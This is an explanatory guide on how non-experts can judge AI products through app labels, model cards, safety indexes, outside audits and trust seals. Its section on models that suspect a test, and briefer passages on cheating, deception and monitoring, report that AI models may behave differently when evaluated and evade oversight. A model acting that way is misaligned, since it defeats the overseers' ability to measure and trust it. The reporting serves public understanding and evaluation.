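Developers rarely gain from admitting to a practice that puts customers off, so an admission is more credible than a denial. If a companion app's label lists messages as data used for advertising, a user can believe this and choose another app. Some developers do declare too much as a precaution. In Khatun and Bello's sample, 40% of labels listed app activity as collected although the policy didn't mention it. On Android, the short version of the label may name only the first two categories of data and give a number for the rest, so users have to open the full label to see every category. Most of the Android users Lin and colleagues interviewed missed important information because they didn't expand the details.

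Anyone can also compare both stores' pages in a web browser. If the age ratings differ, the higher one is the safer guide, and for companion apps that will usually be Apple's. A difference between privacy labels is weaker evidence of a mistake, since the two stores leave out different things, but users can check that point in the privacy policy. They can also compare the age ratings with the minimum age in the app's terms of service. If the company requires users to be 18, a parent has good reason to ignore a Teen rating.

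A high age rating warns about content but doesn't block children unless a parent has switched on the controls. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, had a Teen rating on Google Play in July 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), by late November it was rated 18+ on both Google Play and Apple's App Store, though this varied by country. Thousands of children had reportedly still used it. Apple removed the app worldwide that month, citing sexual content, after journalists who had interviewed parents asked Apple for comment. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reported that the app was still available on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads.

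## What do model cards and company safety grades tell a non-expert?

The main public document about the AI model inside an app is the model card, in which the developer describes the model and reports test results. Few users will open one. They are more likely to learn about its contents indirectly, through the grades that several organisations give AI companies, which depend heavily on what the companies publish.

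### From a short summary to a system card

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, many of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. They wanted every model to come with a page or two on what it was for, how its developers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that the program's reports of a smile were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. A buyer can use that information because it identifies a specific weakness in how the program performs a particular task.

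Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later adopted the format (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). The standard templates include sections on bias, risks and limitations, but these are optional and developers often write little in them.

The largest developers now publish system cards, which cover a model together with its safeguards and can run to more than a hundred pages. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models of the time and found that they emphasised different things. Meta's document for Llama 4 covered environmental footprint at length. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on how the model behaves when working on its own, including whether it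 cheats on tasks, and also assessed the model's welfare. Some laws now require parts of this documentation, but someone comparing two chatbots on one question will often find that only one developer has addressed it.

### Reading one card as a user

OpenAI's August 2025 model card for GPT-5 is a useful example because it contains an unusual amount of information about ChatGPT itself. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so the kinds of claim in the card now matter more than the figures.

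OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes several models. A fast one handles most requests, a slower one reasons at length, and a router chooses between them. The card gives separate results for each model, but a ChatGPT user may not know which one wrote a given answer.

The most relevant results for ordinary users concern errors and flattery. OpenAI found that, on requests resembling real ChatGPT conversations, the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for the fast model than for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Another AI model graded the claims and agreed with human checkers about 75% of the time. OpenAI also reported that in early trials on live traffic, flattering answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Unlike most cards, this one reports on the product that people use, but no outsider checked these results.

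Outsiders did examine other parts of the system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, looked at how much GPT-5 could do on its own, and Apollo Research tested it for deception. Other groups tried to get past the safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

| Topic | Does the evidence concern ChatGPT itself? | Who tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Partly; the requests resembled real ones | OpenAI |
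| Flattery | Yes, partly on live traffic | OpenAI |
| Deception and dangerous autonomy | Mostly the model | OpenAI and outside groups |
| Help with biological weapons | The model and its safeguards | OpenAI and outside groups |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | No results in the original card | OpenAI, in a supplement two months later |
| How long OpenAI keeps chats | Not covered | Nobody |

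The outside testers focus on rare, very large risks. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the tests behind a phrase like "independently tested before release" may not have covered the advice a user gets about a rash. The card also can't show whether other companies' apps that ran on GPT-5 with their own instructions and filters are trustworthy.

A non-expert can check a model card in ten minutes by searching for the product's name, then looking at who ran each test and when. If the name never appears, the results are about the model rather than the product.

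### What audits of the documents have found

Most cards are far less detailed than OpenAI's. Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often only in general terms. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so even a determined reader would struggle to compare them.

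Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about 75% of the models had dedicated safety fields. The amount of risk information in a card depended on who had made the model. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so users can't infer it from a model's popularity either. However, the study counted keywords, and a card can mention bias many times without reporting any tests for it. The researchers note that many safety sections consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and don't explain how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail.

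In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had AI models search for and score the public documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. The largest gaps were in reporting on deception, false statements and child safety. Each topic was worth up to 4 points per model, and the documentation earned 26% of the available points for deception, 38% for false statements and 42% for child safety.

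A high score in that exercise means a developer described its tests in detail. A developer that thoroughly documented its model doing very poorly on child safety would still get the full 4 points. Describing the model's internal design is also worth 4 points, while the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, are worth only 1.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and examined whether anyone could repeat the tests. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as how random the model's wording was or how long its answers could be. When developers and outsiders had both reported the same test, outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

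Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. That party was not always the developer, so the share of results reported only by the developer is lower. When several organisations did report on the same thing, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the groups. Different test settings could explain much of this without any dishonesty, but a reader who sees a single score in a card should allow for a sizeable error.

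Better documentation would help specialists spot weak tests, but it would not make the tests stronger. A developer could record every setting of a test with 20 easy questions, publish the answers and satisfy any documentation checklist, and users would still know almost nothing about how the product handles a difficult conversation.

### A score for disclosure

The best-known grade for openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. A company earns one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, from the sources of its training data to its rules for users.

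*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, and the models in this one, which include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, are now old (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

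The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some questions, made others harder, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, compared with about 55 for the same nine companies the year before. Part of that roughly 6-point fall may come from the harder questions.

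Some companies clearly became more secretive. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 well after people had started using it. Of the companies the researchers approached, the share that agreed to submit a report about themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

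Companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, so the people least able to investigate a product also get the least information about it. On training data, computing power and the other ingredients of a model, the four business suppliers earned about five times as many points on average as the rest. A plausible reason is that a bank's lawyers can refuse to sign until a supplier answers their questions, whereas someone downloading a free chatbot has no such leverage.

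Even a high score doesn't directly measure safety. A company that announced it would keep every chat forever and use them all for advertising would still have been open about its practices. The total can also hide the few answers that a user would want. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, which earned only two points that Anthropic didn't, but one of those was for disclosing enough about its policy on keeping and deleting data.

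Disclosure has some value as a signal because journalists, researchers and courts can test a specific claim once a company has published it, and a company with something to hide has more to lose by publishing. But effort spent on reporting also raises a company's score on the index. Companies that wrote their own reports and argued their case with the researchers scored considerably higher. IBM may have put more work into its answers than into its safeguards, and readers can't tell from its score whether it did.

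### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, tries to grade the safety of leading AI companies. Twice a year, it collects evidence about them and asks outside experts to assign letter grades. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+.

The reviewers saw evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly public documents and news reports, along with five companies' answers to a questionnaire. They graded each area they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get the overall grade.

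| Company | Overall | Current harms | Order in the 2025 Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | 5 |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | 6 |
| xAI | F | F | 8 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 4 |
| Mistral | F | F | 7 |

The last column ranks only the eight companies that appear in both indexes.

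"Current harms" is the area closest to a user's concerns, and a company's grade there can differ substantially from its overall grade. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms but finished behind it overall. The other five areas include whistleblower protection and plans for AI that could exceed human abilities, which matter for society but are less relevant to a parent choosing a homework helper. A change of one letter grade on current harms moves the overall score by only a sixth of a grade, because all six areas count equally.

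The name "current harms" also promises more than the area contains. Four of its nine indicators are sets of standard test questions that researchers put to the models. The other five are:

- protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards
- marks that identify AI-generated content
- user privacy
- the company's record of serious incidents
- military use

User privacy would make up about 2% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted the nine equally, though they didn't have to. The institute concedes that test scores are only a "floor" and probably understate the harm, citing self-harm and psychosis linked to chatbots as examples of what they miss. The reviewers are independent, but much of their evidence comes from the companies, whose claims the institute can't verify and whose official reports it has to assume are truthful.

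The companies in the index don't pay for their grades, and the reviewers are volunteers, but the institute is a campaigning organisation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute's campaigning affects two of the 37 indicators. One credits companies for completing its own questionnaire, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

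A group that campaigns for stricter rules benefits when the whole industry looks bad, but has less to gain from ranking one company above another. Readers can therefore trust the ranking somewhat more than the grades themselves. A panel with different views about catastrophic risk might have given a B instead of a C+ and still ranked Anthropic first.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify. It argued that its business customers can add the safety controls that suit them, and that open scrutiny is better than a few companies deciding behind closed doors. The objection is partly fair, because no company can stop people from retraining a model they have already downloaded, and one of the indicators covers this. But Alibaba and Z.ai also release models this way and got a C- on current harms. A company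 that releases its models can also still publish a safety plan and protect whistleblowers, and the institute faulted Mistral for not having published such a plan.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the index for judging suppliers rather than products, which seems right. It doesn't cover the makers of specialised companion apps at all. A user of Replika or Character.AI will find no grade for the company that decides how the companion behaves.

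### A ranking of 500 companies

Cybernews, a technology news site, has tried to cover the rest of the market with a ranking that gives 500 companies a score out of 100 for security, privacy, transparency and public perception. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, Google's Gemini came first, followed by Krisp and Fireflies.ai, two meeting assistants.

The four parts of the score measure such different things that the total is hard to interpret. The average was 90 for transparency but only 32 for security, so a company can earn a respectable total despite weak security. The score also includes public perception, so it partly reflects popularity, which a buyer may be trying to discount. Large companies averaged 82 and the smallest averaged 56, which may mean that large companies are safer or just that they have more people writing policies.

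The individual findings on privacy are more useful than the ranking. Cybernews read the companies' privacy policies and found that 63% didn't make clear whether they train AI on customers' data, and 65% didn't state how long they keep it. Anyone can look for those two answers in the policy of a product they are considering.

### What outside reviewers are allowed to see

Developers' documents are more credible when outsiders have examined the evidence behind them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example because Anthropic invited an outside organisation, METR, to review parts of it. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the 186-page report covers three catastrophic threats, including misalignment, which here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report doesn't cover everyday problems such as false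 information.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed on balance, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that the main reason for agreeing gets weaker as models become more capable.

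The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the published criticism suggests that it didn't suppress bad news. However, the internal version included examples, unavailable to ordinary readers, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence implied.

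METR got much more access for a later assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. That may well be true, and METR was free to disclose the removals. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

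An outside reviewer can also disagree with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a complete and honest record of a test may mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests new models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

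A model may consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway, as a careful person might when given an odd request. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

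A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let *s* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, *a* its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. The test will then find a rate of

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test cases, and that it never misbehaves when suspicious but does so 10% of the time otherwise. The test would find bad behaviour in 0.4% of cases. If real users hardly ever aroused the model's suspicion, they would encounter bad behaviour about 25 times as often. The two misbehaviour rates here are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. If they were equal, the model's suspicion would not affect the test result.

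The problem probably affects some claims in a system card more than others. Results on knowledge should be fairly reliable, because a model that doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can't produce it just because someone is testing. Results on conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or respects limits, are less reliable, because a model can behave differently when it is tested. Developers could once hope to detect this by reading the model's written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

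### Has anyone compared the grades with how products behave?

No published study seems to have compared any of these grades with the harm that products do, the way researchers compared crash ratings with deaths. Outsiders can still compare the grades with each other.

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index. Ranking them from 1 to 8 in each and taking the difference *d* between each company's two ranks gives Spearman's rank correlation, for which 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship:

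$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.79$$

The two indexes agree closely, though they are supposed to measure different things. Companies that disclose more may also be more careful. But the safety reviewers worked mainly from what companies had published, and one of their six areas is information sharing, so the safety grade may partly measure disclosure too. With only eight companies, we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

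Scores for documentation don't always agree either, so a company could quote whichever result it liked. xAI scored about 80% in the study by Mamirov and colleagues, among the best results, but it got 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index and an F on the AI Safety Index. The study included newer xAI models than the Transparency Index did and gave almost half its points to safety topics, while the Transparency Index has many questions about training data and computing power.

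Checking the grades against real harm would be difficult. With only nine companies, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 or higher to stand out from chance. The AI Safety Index already counts incidents in its grades, so the grades would partly match any measure of harm based on lawsuits and reported incidents. To compare rates of harm, researchers would also need the number of conversations on each product by type of user and request, which AI companies don't routinely publish.

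## What does a certification mark or trust label prove?

At least one trust seal has been checked against real behaviour, which the grades of AI companies still have not. In the 2000s, many websites displayed the seal of TRUSTe, an American company that certified how sites handled personal data and whose customers included Microsoft and eBay. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular websites to see whether those with the seal behaved better.

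The evidence on how websites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed programs from the sites on an isolated virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

| | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Passed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
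| Sites without it | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |

The odds of a bad site are the number that failed divided by the number that passed. Comparing the odds with and without the seal gives

$$\frac{50/874}{13{,}148/515{,}309} \approx \frac{0.057}{0.026} \approx 2.2$$

A visitor who noticed the seal should therefore have become slightly more suspicious. Only slightly, because nearly 95% of the certified sites passed.

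The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways than plain-text pages can. The association was about a third weaker among those sites, so part of the raw gap probably reflects the kind of site that applied for a seal. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so the choice of SiteAdvisor as the measure calls for some caution.

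### Why bad sites wanted the seal

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people its provider least wants, as health insurance appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A famous shop gains little from a trust seal because customers already trust it, but an unknown site that plans to pass on its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot. Strict requirements would keep such a site away, since it would have to change its business to qualify. But TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments, so a bad site could qualify almost as easily as a good one.

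TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. It charged up to $7,999 a year for a certificate and earned nothing from turning a site away. By Edelman's account, it had revoked two certificates in ten years and had required no changes in response to 3,416 complaints since January 2003. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes members outside the list of popular sites.) Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, so the trend is approximate. But it fits the idea that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could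 then benefit from.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It came from the Better Business Bureau, whose local branches handle complaints about firms, and applicants had to be members with a satisfactory record. Only three of its 287 sites, about 1%, failed. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. Among the more complex sites, certified sites did worse than uncertified ones in the published estimate. The strict approach also had drawbacks. Applications were slow, BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

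### TRUSTe's reply and the regulator's case

TRUSTe (2006) answered an early version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every certified site had to make changes before being certified. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. Two of the four sites that Edelman had criticised by name had left the programme, and TRUSTe said a third had never belonged and was on its public list by mistake.

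Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its certificate for more than 13 months. Some of the mistaken listings had lasted at least 17 months and would have misled any consumer who checked the official list during that time.

TRUSTe had the stronger argument about what its seal covered. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for sending excessive email or bundling adware, and TRUSTe's website seal restricted neither. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have kept every promise that TRUSTe had certified. But visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe to deal with, and few would have known how little it covered.

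TRUSTe's description of its own checks also proved unreliable. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused it of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had said it recertified every company each year, but according to the FTC, it skipped this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also let customers keep describing TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

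TRUSTe paid $200,000 and settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. For seven years, nobody could tell from a seal whether TRUSTe had checked the site recently, though a skipped check doesn't mean the site had misbehaved.

### How Energy Star certified a petrol-powered alarm clock

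A government mark can fail in much the same way. Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products, and until 2010 its administrators mostly accepted manufacturers' figures without checking them. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the process undercover. The office's report, *Energy Star Program* (2010), describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers and applied to certify 20 nonexistent products, with invented figures that met the requirements.

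Energy Star approved 15 of the fake products. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Another approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A third was an air cleaner, and its picture on the fake company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Real companies tried to order products from two of the fake manufacturers because they had found them on Energy Star's website.

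Four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. Energy Star rejected two of those because the outside body had not tested or certified them. It approved the third, the air cleaner, after accepting an email instead of a safety file number, and it never answered about the fourth. It rejected none of the 16 products that needed no outside verification.

The investigation shows that a dishonest manufacturer could easily have obtained the Energy Star label. It doesn't show how many real products with the label wasted energy. It also couldn't test Energy Star's checks on goods already on sale, because the fake products never reached the shops.

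By September 2010, Energy Star was ending self-certification (Schwartz, 2010, *Energy Star to Require Third-Party Testing*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, describes the present system in *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*. A recognised laboratory must test a product, and an independent certification body must approve the results, before the product can carry the label. The EPA also requires repeat tests of products already on sale. After the reforms, Energy Star planned to retest at least 10% of certified basic models. The EPA may nominate up to half of the products for these tests, and the certification bodies choose the rest at random.

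The EPA publishes the failures, so outsiders can judge how well the label works. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that 1,218 models underwent these tests in 2023 and that the agency disqualified 74, which it counts as 94% compliance. Light bulbs, light fittings and decorative lights made up 132 of the tested models and 45 of the disqualified ones. Among all other products, 29 of 1,086 models were disqualified, or under 3%. These shares are approximate because some of the disqualifications followed tests from an earlier year, but a buyer could rely on the label more for a refrigerator than for a lamp.

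Manufacturers still pay the certification bodies that run the repeat tests, so the conflict of interest that Edelman saw at TRUSTe remains. But manufacturers now can't predict which models the certifiers will pick for retesting, and a failure becomes public under the product's name. Energy Star also has an easier job than a chatbot certifier would, because a refrigerator's electricity use is a single number that any competent laboratory can measure again.

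### Marks that AI companies hold now

The mark a user is most likely to find on an AI company's website is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers a company's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures the company uses to identify and handle the risks of its AI. An auditor checks that the company has this system and follows it. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of wrong medical answers or a required response to a suicidal user, so two certified companies can have products that differ greatly in safety.

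Anthropic, for example, got its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited certification firm. Anthropic (2025) called it independent validation of a framework for managing risks, and Microsoft describes its certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot in similar terms. Both descriptions are fair, but a hurried reader could easily mistake either for a claim about how the chatbot behaves. To guard against the same mistake, international rules for firms that certify management systems forbid their clients to put the mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified.

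A certificate's scope also matters, because some badges on a company's security page may not apply to the product a customer uses. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says that the company's ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers both consumer and business products, but the audits of security and privacy controls listed there name ChatGPT's business versions and the service for programmers. The free and personal subscription versions of ChatGPT don't appear in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table of audited products. Their absence doesn't mean they are insecure, but a person who uses the free version can't count those audits as evidence about it.

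One of OpenAI's badges is for the first level of STAR, a cloud security register. The small print on the badge reads "Self-Assessment", but the text beside it says the products have "been evaluated by" the body that runs the register. This badge for a self-declaration appears in the same row as badges for outside audits, and most visitors would probably not notice the difference.

Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a help article about its commercial products and sends users of its consumer plans to a different page. Those users would need to check the scope written on the certificate to see whether it covers the consumer app. Outsiders can confirm that the certificate exists because the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records it. Microsoft offers customers the audit report as well as the certificate. Registers like the STAR Registry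 list the companies that passed, but there is no public list of those that applied and failed.

UL Solutions, the commercial successor to a laboratory once funded by fire insurers, now certifies AI as well as appliances. Its UL 3115 programme assesses the AI in a particular product, so it is closer to what a buyer wants than a certificate covering how a company manages AI. UL Solutions also verifies companies' claims about how transparent their models are, but this only checks what they disclose.

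In the European Union, the AI Act requires a CE mark on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The EU is still phasing in these rules. For most high-risk categories, the company assesses its own system, so the mark is a self-declaration backed by legal penalties. An ordinary chatbot isn't in any of these categories. A talking toy or smart speaker will usually have a CE mark anyway, because other EU laws require one for things like electrical safety and radio equipment, so a parent can't learn from the mark what a toy might say to a child.

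Companies can test their own systems with AI Verify, Singapore's official testing framework, but it has no pass mark and issues no certificate. Shoppers there may see labels from the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which rates smart devices at one of four levels. The two lower levels rely on the manufacturer's declaration, while the two higher ones require tests by an outside laboratory. All four concern security against hackers, so even the top level on a voice assistant is not evidence that its advice is reliable.

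| Mark | Product or process? | Who pays? | Does the public see refusals? | Do consumer chatbots carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | The company | No | Some of their makers hold it |
| UL Solutions' AI certification | Product | The manufacturer | No | Apparently no major one |
| EU CE mark for high-risk AI | Product, plus the maker's quality procedures | The company | No | No, unless the use is high-risk |
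| Singapore's AI Verify | System and process, usually self-tested | The company | Nobody can fail | It isn't a label |
| Singapore's cybersecurity label | Device | The manufacturer | No | Only devices that contain one |

None of these marks combines the three things that made Energy Star more reliable after 2010: outside testing of the product, random retests and a public list of failures.

### People respond to labels that mean nothing

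Several recent experiments have found that labels raise people's trust in AI. In each, the researchers invented both the label and the product.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments. In the first two, 128 and 232 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to assess applications. Those who also saw a certificate for "trustworthy AI" trusted the system more and were more willing to use it. When the certificate listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, trust rose by another half a point or so on a seven-point scale, although participants had learned nothing more about how the system performed. A company could add such a list at no cost to look more trustworthy.

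The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. On average, they rated the system's competence 5.1 out of 7 with the certificate and 4.3 without it. The label had about the same effect for software that decides on job or university applications as for software that recommends songs and TV series. This is a little worrying, because ideally people would want more than a logo before letting software judge their job application.

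People who had seen a certified system also rated a different, uncertified system as less competent, with an average of 3.9 instead of 4.2. There was no clear effect on whether they thought it cared about them or acted with integrity. The participants had read an explicit statement that the second system "has not received a certification label", which companies don't normally advertise. In Pfeuffer's experiment, where the label was just missing, people gave unlabelled products middling ratings. A missing seal may therefore go largely unnoticed until somebody points it out, which can put an honest company that never applied at a disadvantage.

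Pfeuffer also reports that the labels did not affect people's opinions of the brands. By the study's calculation, the data were about 25 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. But each brand appeared with its label only once, and repeated exposure might have an effect. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust either, though they were vague. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting the green ones more and the red ones less. Their self-rated knowledge did not stop them from relying on colours that had no criteria behind them.

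Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, so they had nothing to do with the quality of the products. Such experiments don't show whether a buyer should believe a real seal, but they help explain why bad companies would want one. TRUSTe recruited customers with a case study of a website that reported more registrations thanks to the seal, a result that would appeal to bad sites as much as good ones.

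### Warnings change opinions more easily than decisions

A label can also warn people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

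- a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the study measured. The two warnings lowered trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations, which would put someone in the middle of the warned group at about the 43rd percentile for trust among people who saw no banner. Warned participants also found the chatbot slightly less objective and were slightly less keen to use it again, but they felt just as understood and cared for.

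Neither warning reliably changed people's views of the quarrel. After talking to the flattering chatbot, people who had seen a warning were about as convinced they were right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who had seen none. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings could give a false sense of protection.

The contrast between opinions and influence is less sharp than it sounds. The longer warning reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and their trust in the chatbot's performance by a similar 0.11, which was significant. It is safer to conclude that the banner had small effects on everything, and that any benefit to people's judgment was too small for a study of this size to detect. Either way, a parent or regulator shouldn't rely on a banner to protect people from a chatbot that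 the company could train to flatter less.

### Proposals for stricter certification and audits

Pfeuffer argues for compulsory labels with several levels. With a voluntary seal, buyers can't tell whether a product without one failed the assessment or was never assessed. If every product had to show a grade, the worst ones could no longer pass for products that were never assessed, and the kind of adverse selection seen with TRUSTe would disappear. But Pfeuffer also says that objective criteria for such grades don't yet exist. This is a serious obstacle, because without good criteria people would trust grades that nobody can justify.

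In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, the Digital Trust Council proposes independent certification that puts more weight on how products work in practice. That would make assessment more expensive, since the certifier would have to reassess the product whenever the company changed its filters or instructions. A large company could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of users, while a small one might have to pay nearly as much for an app with a few thousand. If that kept small companies from applying, their lack of a certificate would be better evidence of a tight budget than of an unsafe product.

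*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside auditors verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most advanced models, using confidential information that the companies could never publish. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company or its AI tries to deceive the auditor. Unlike a statement that "experts reviewed the model", a published level would show outsiders how thorough the audit was.

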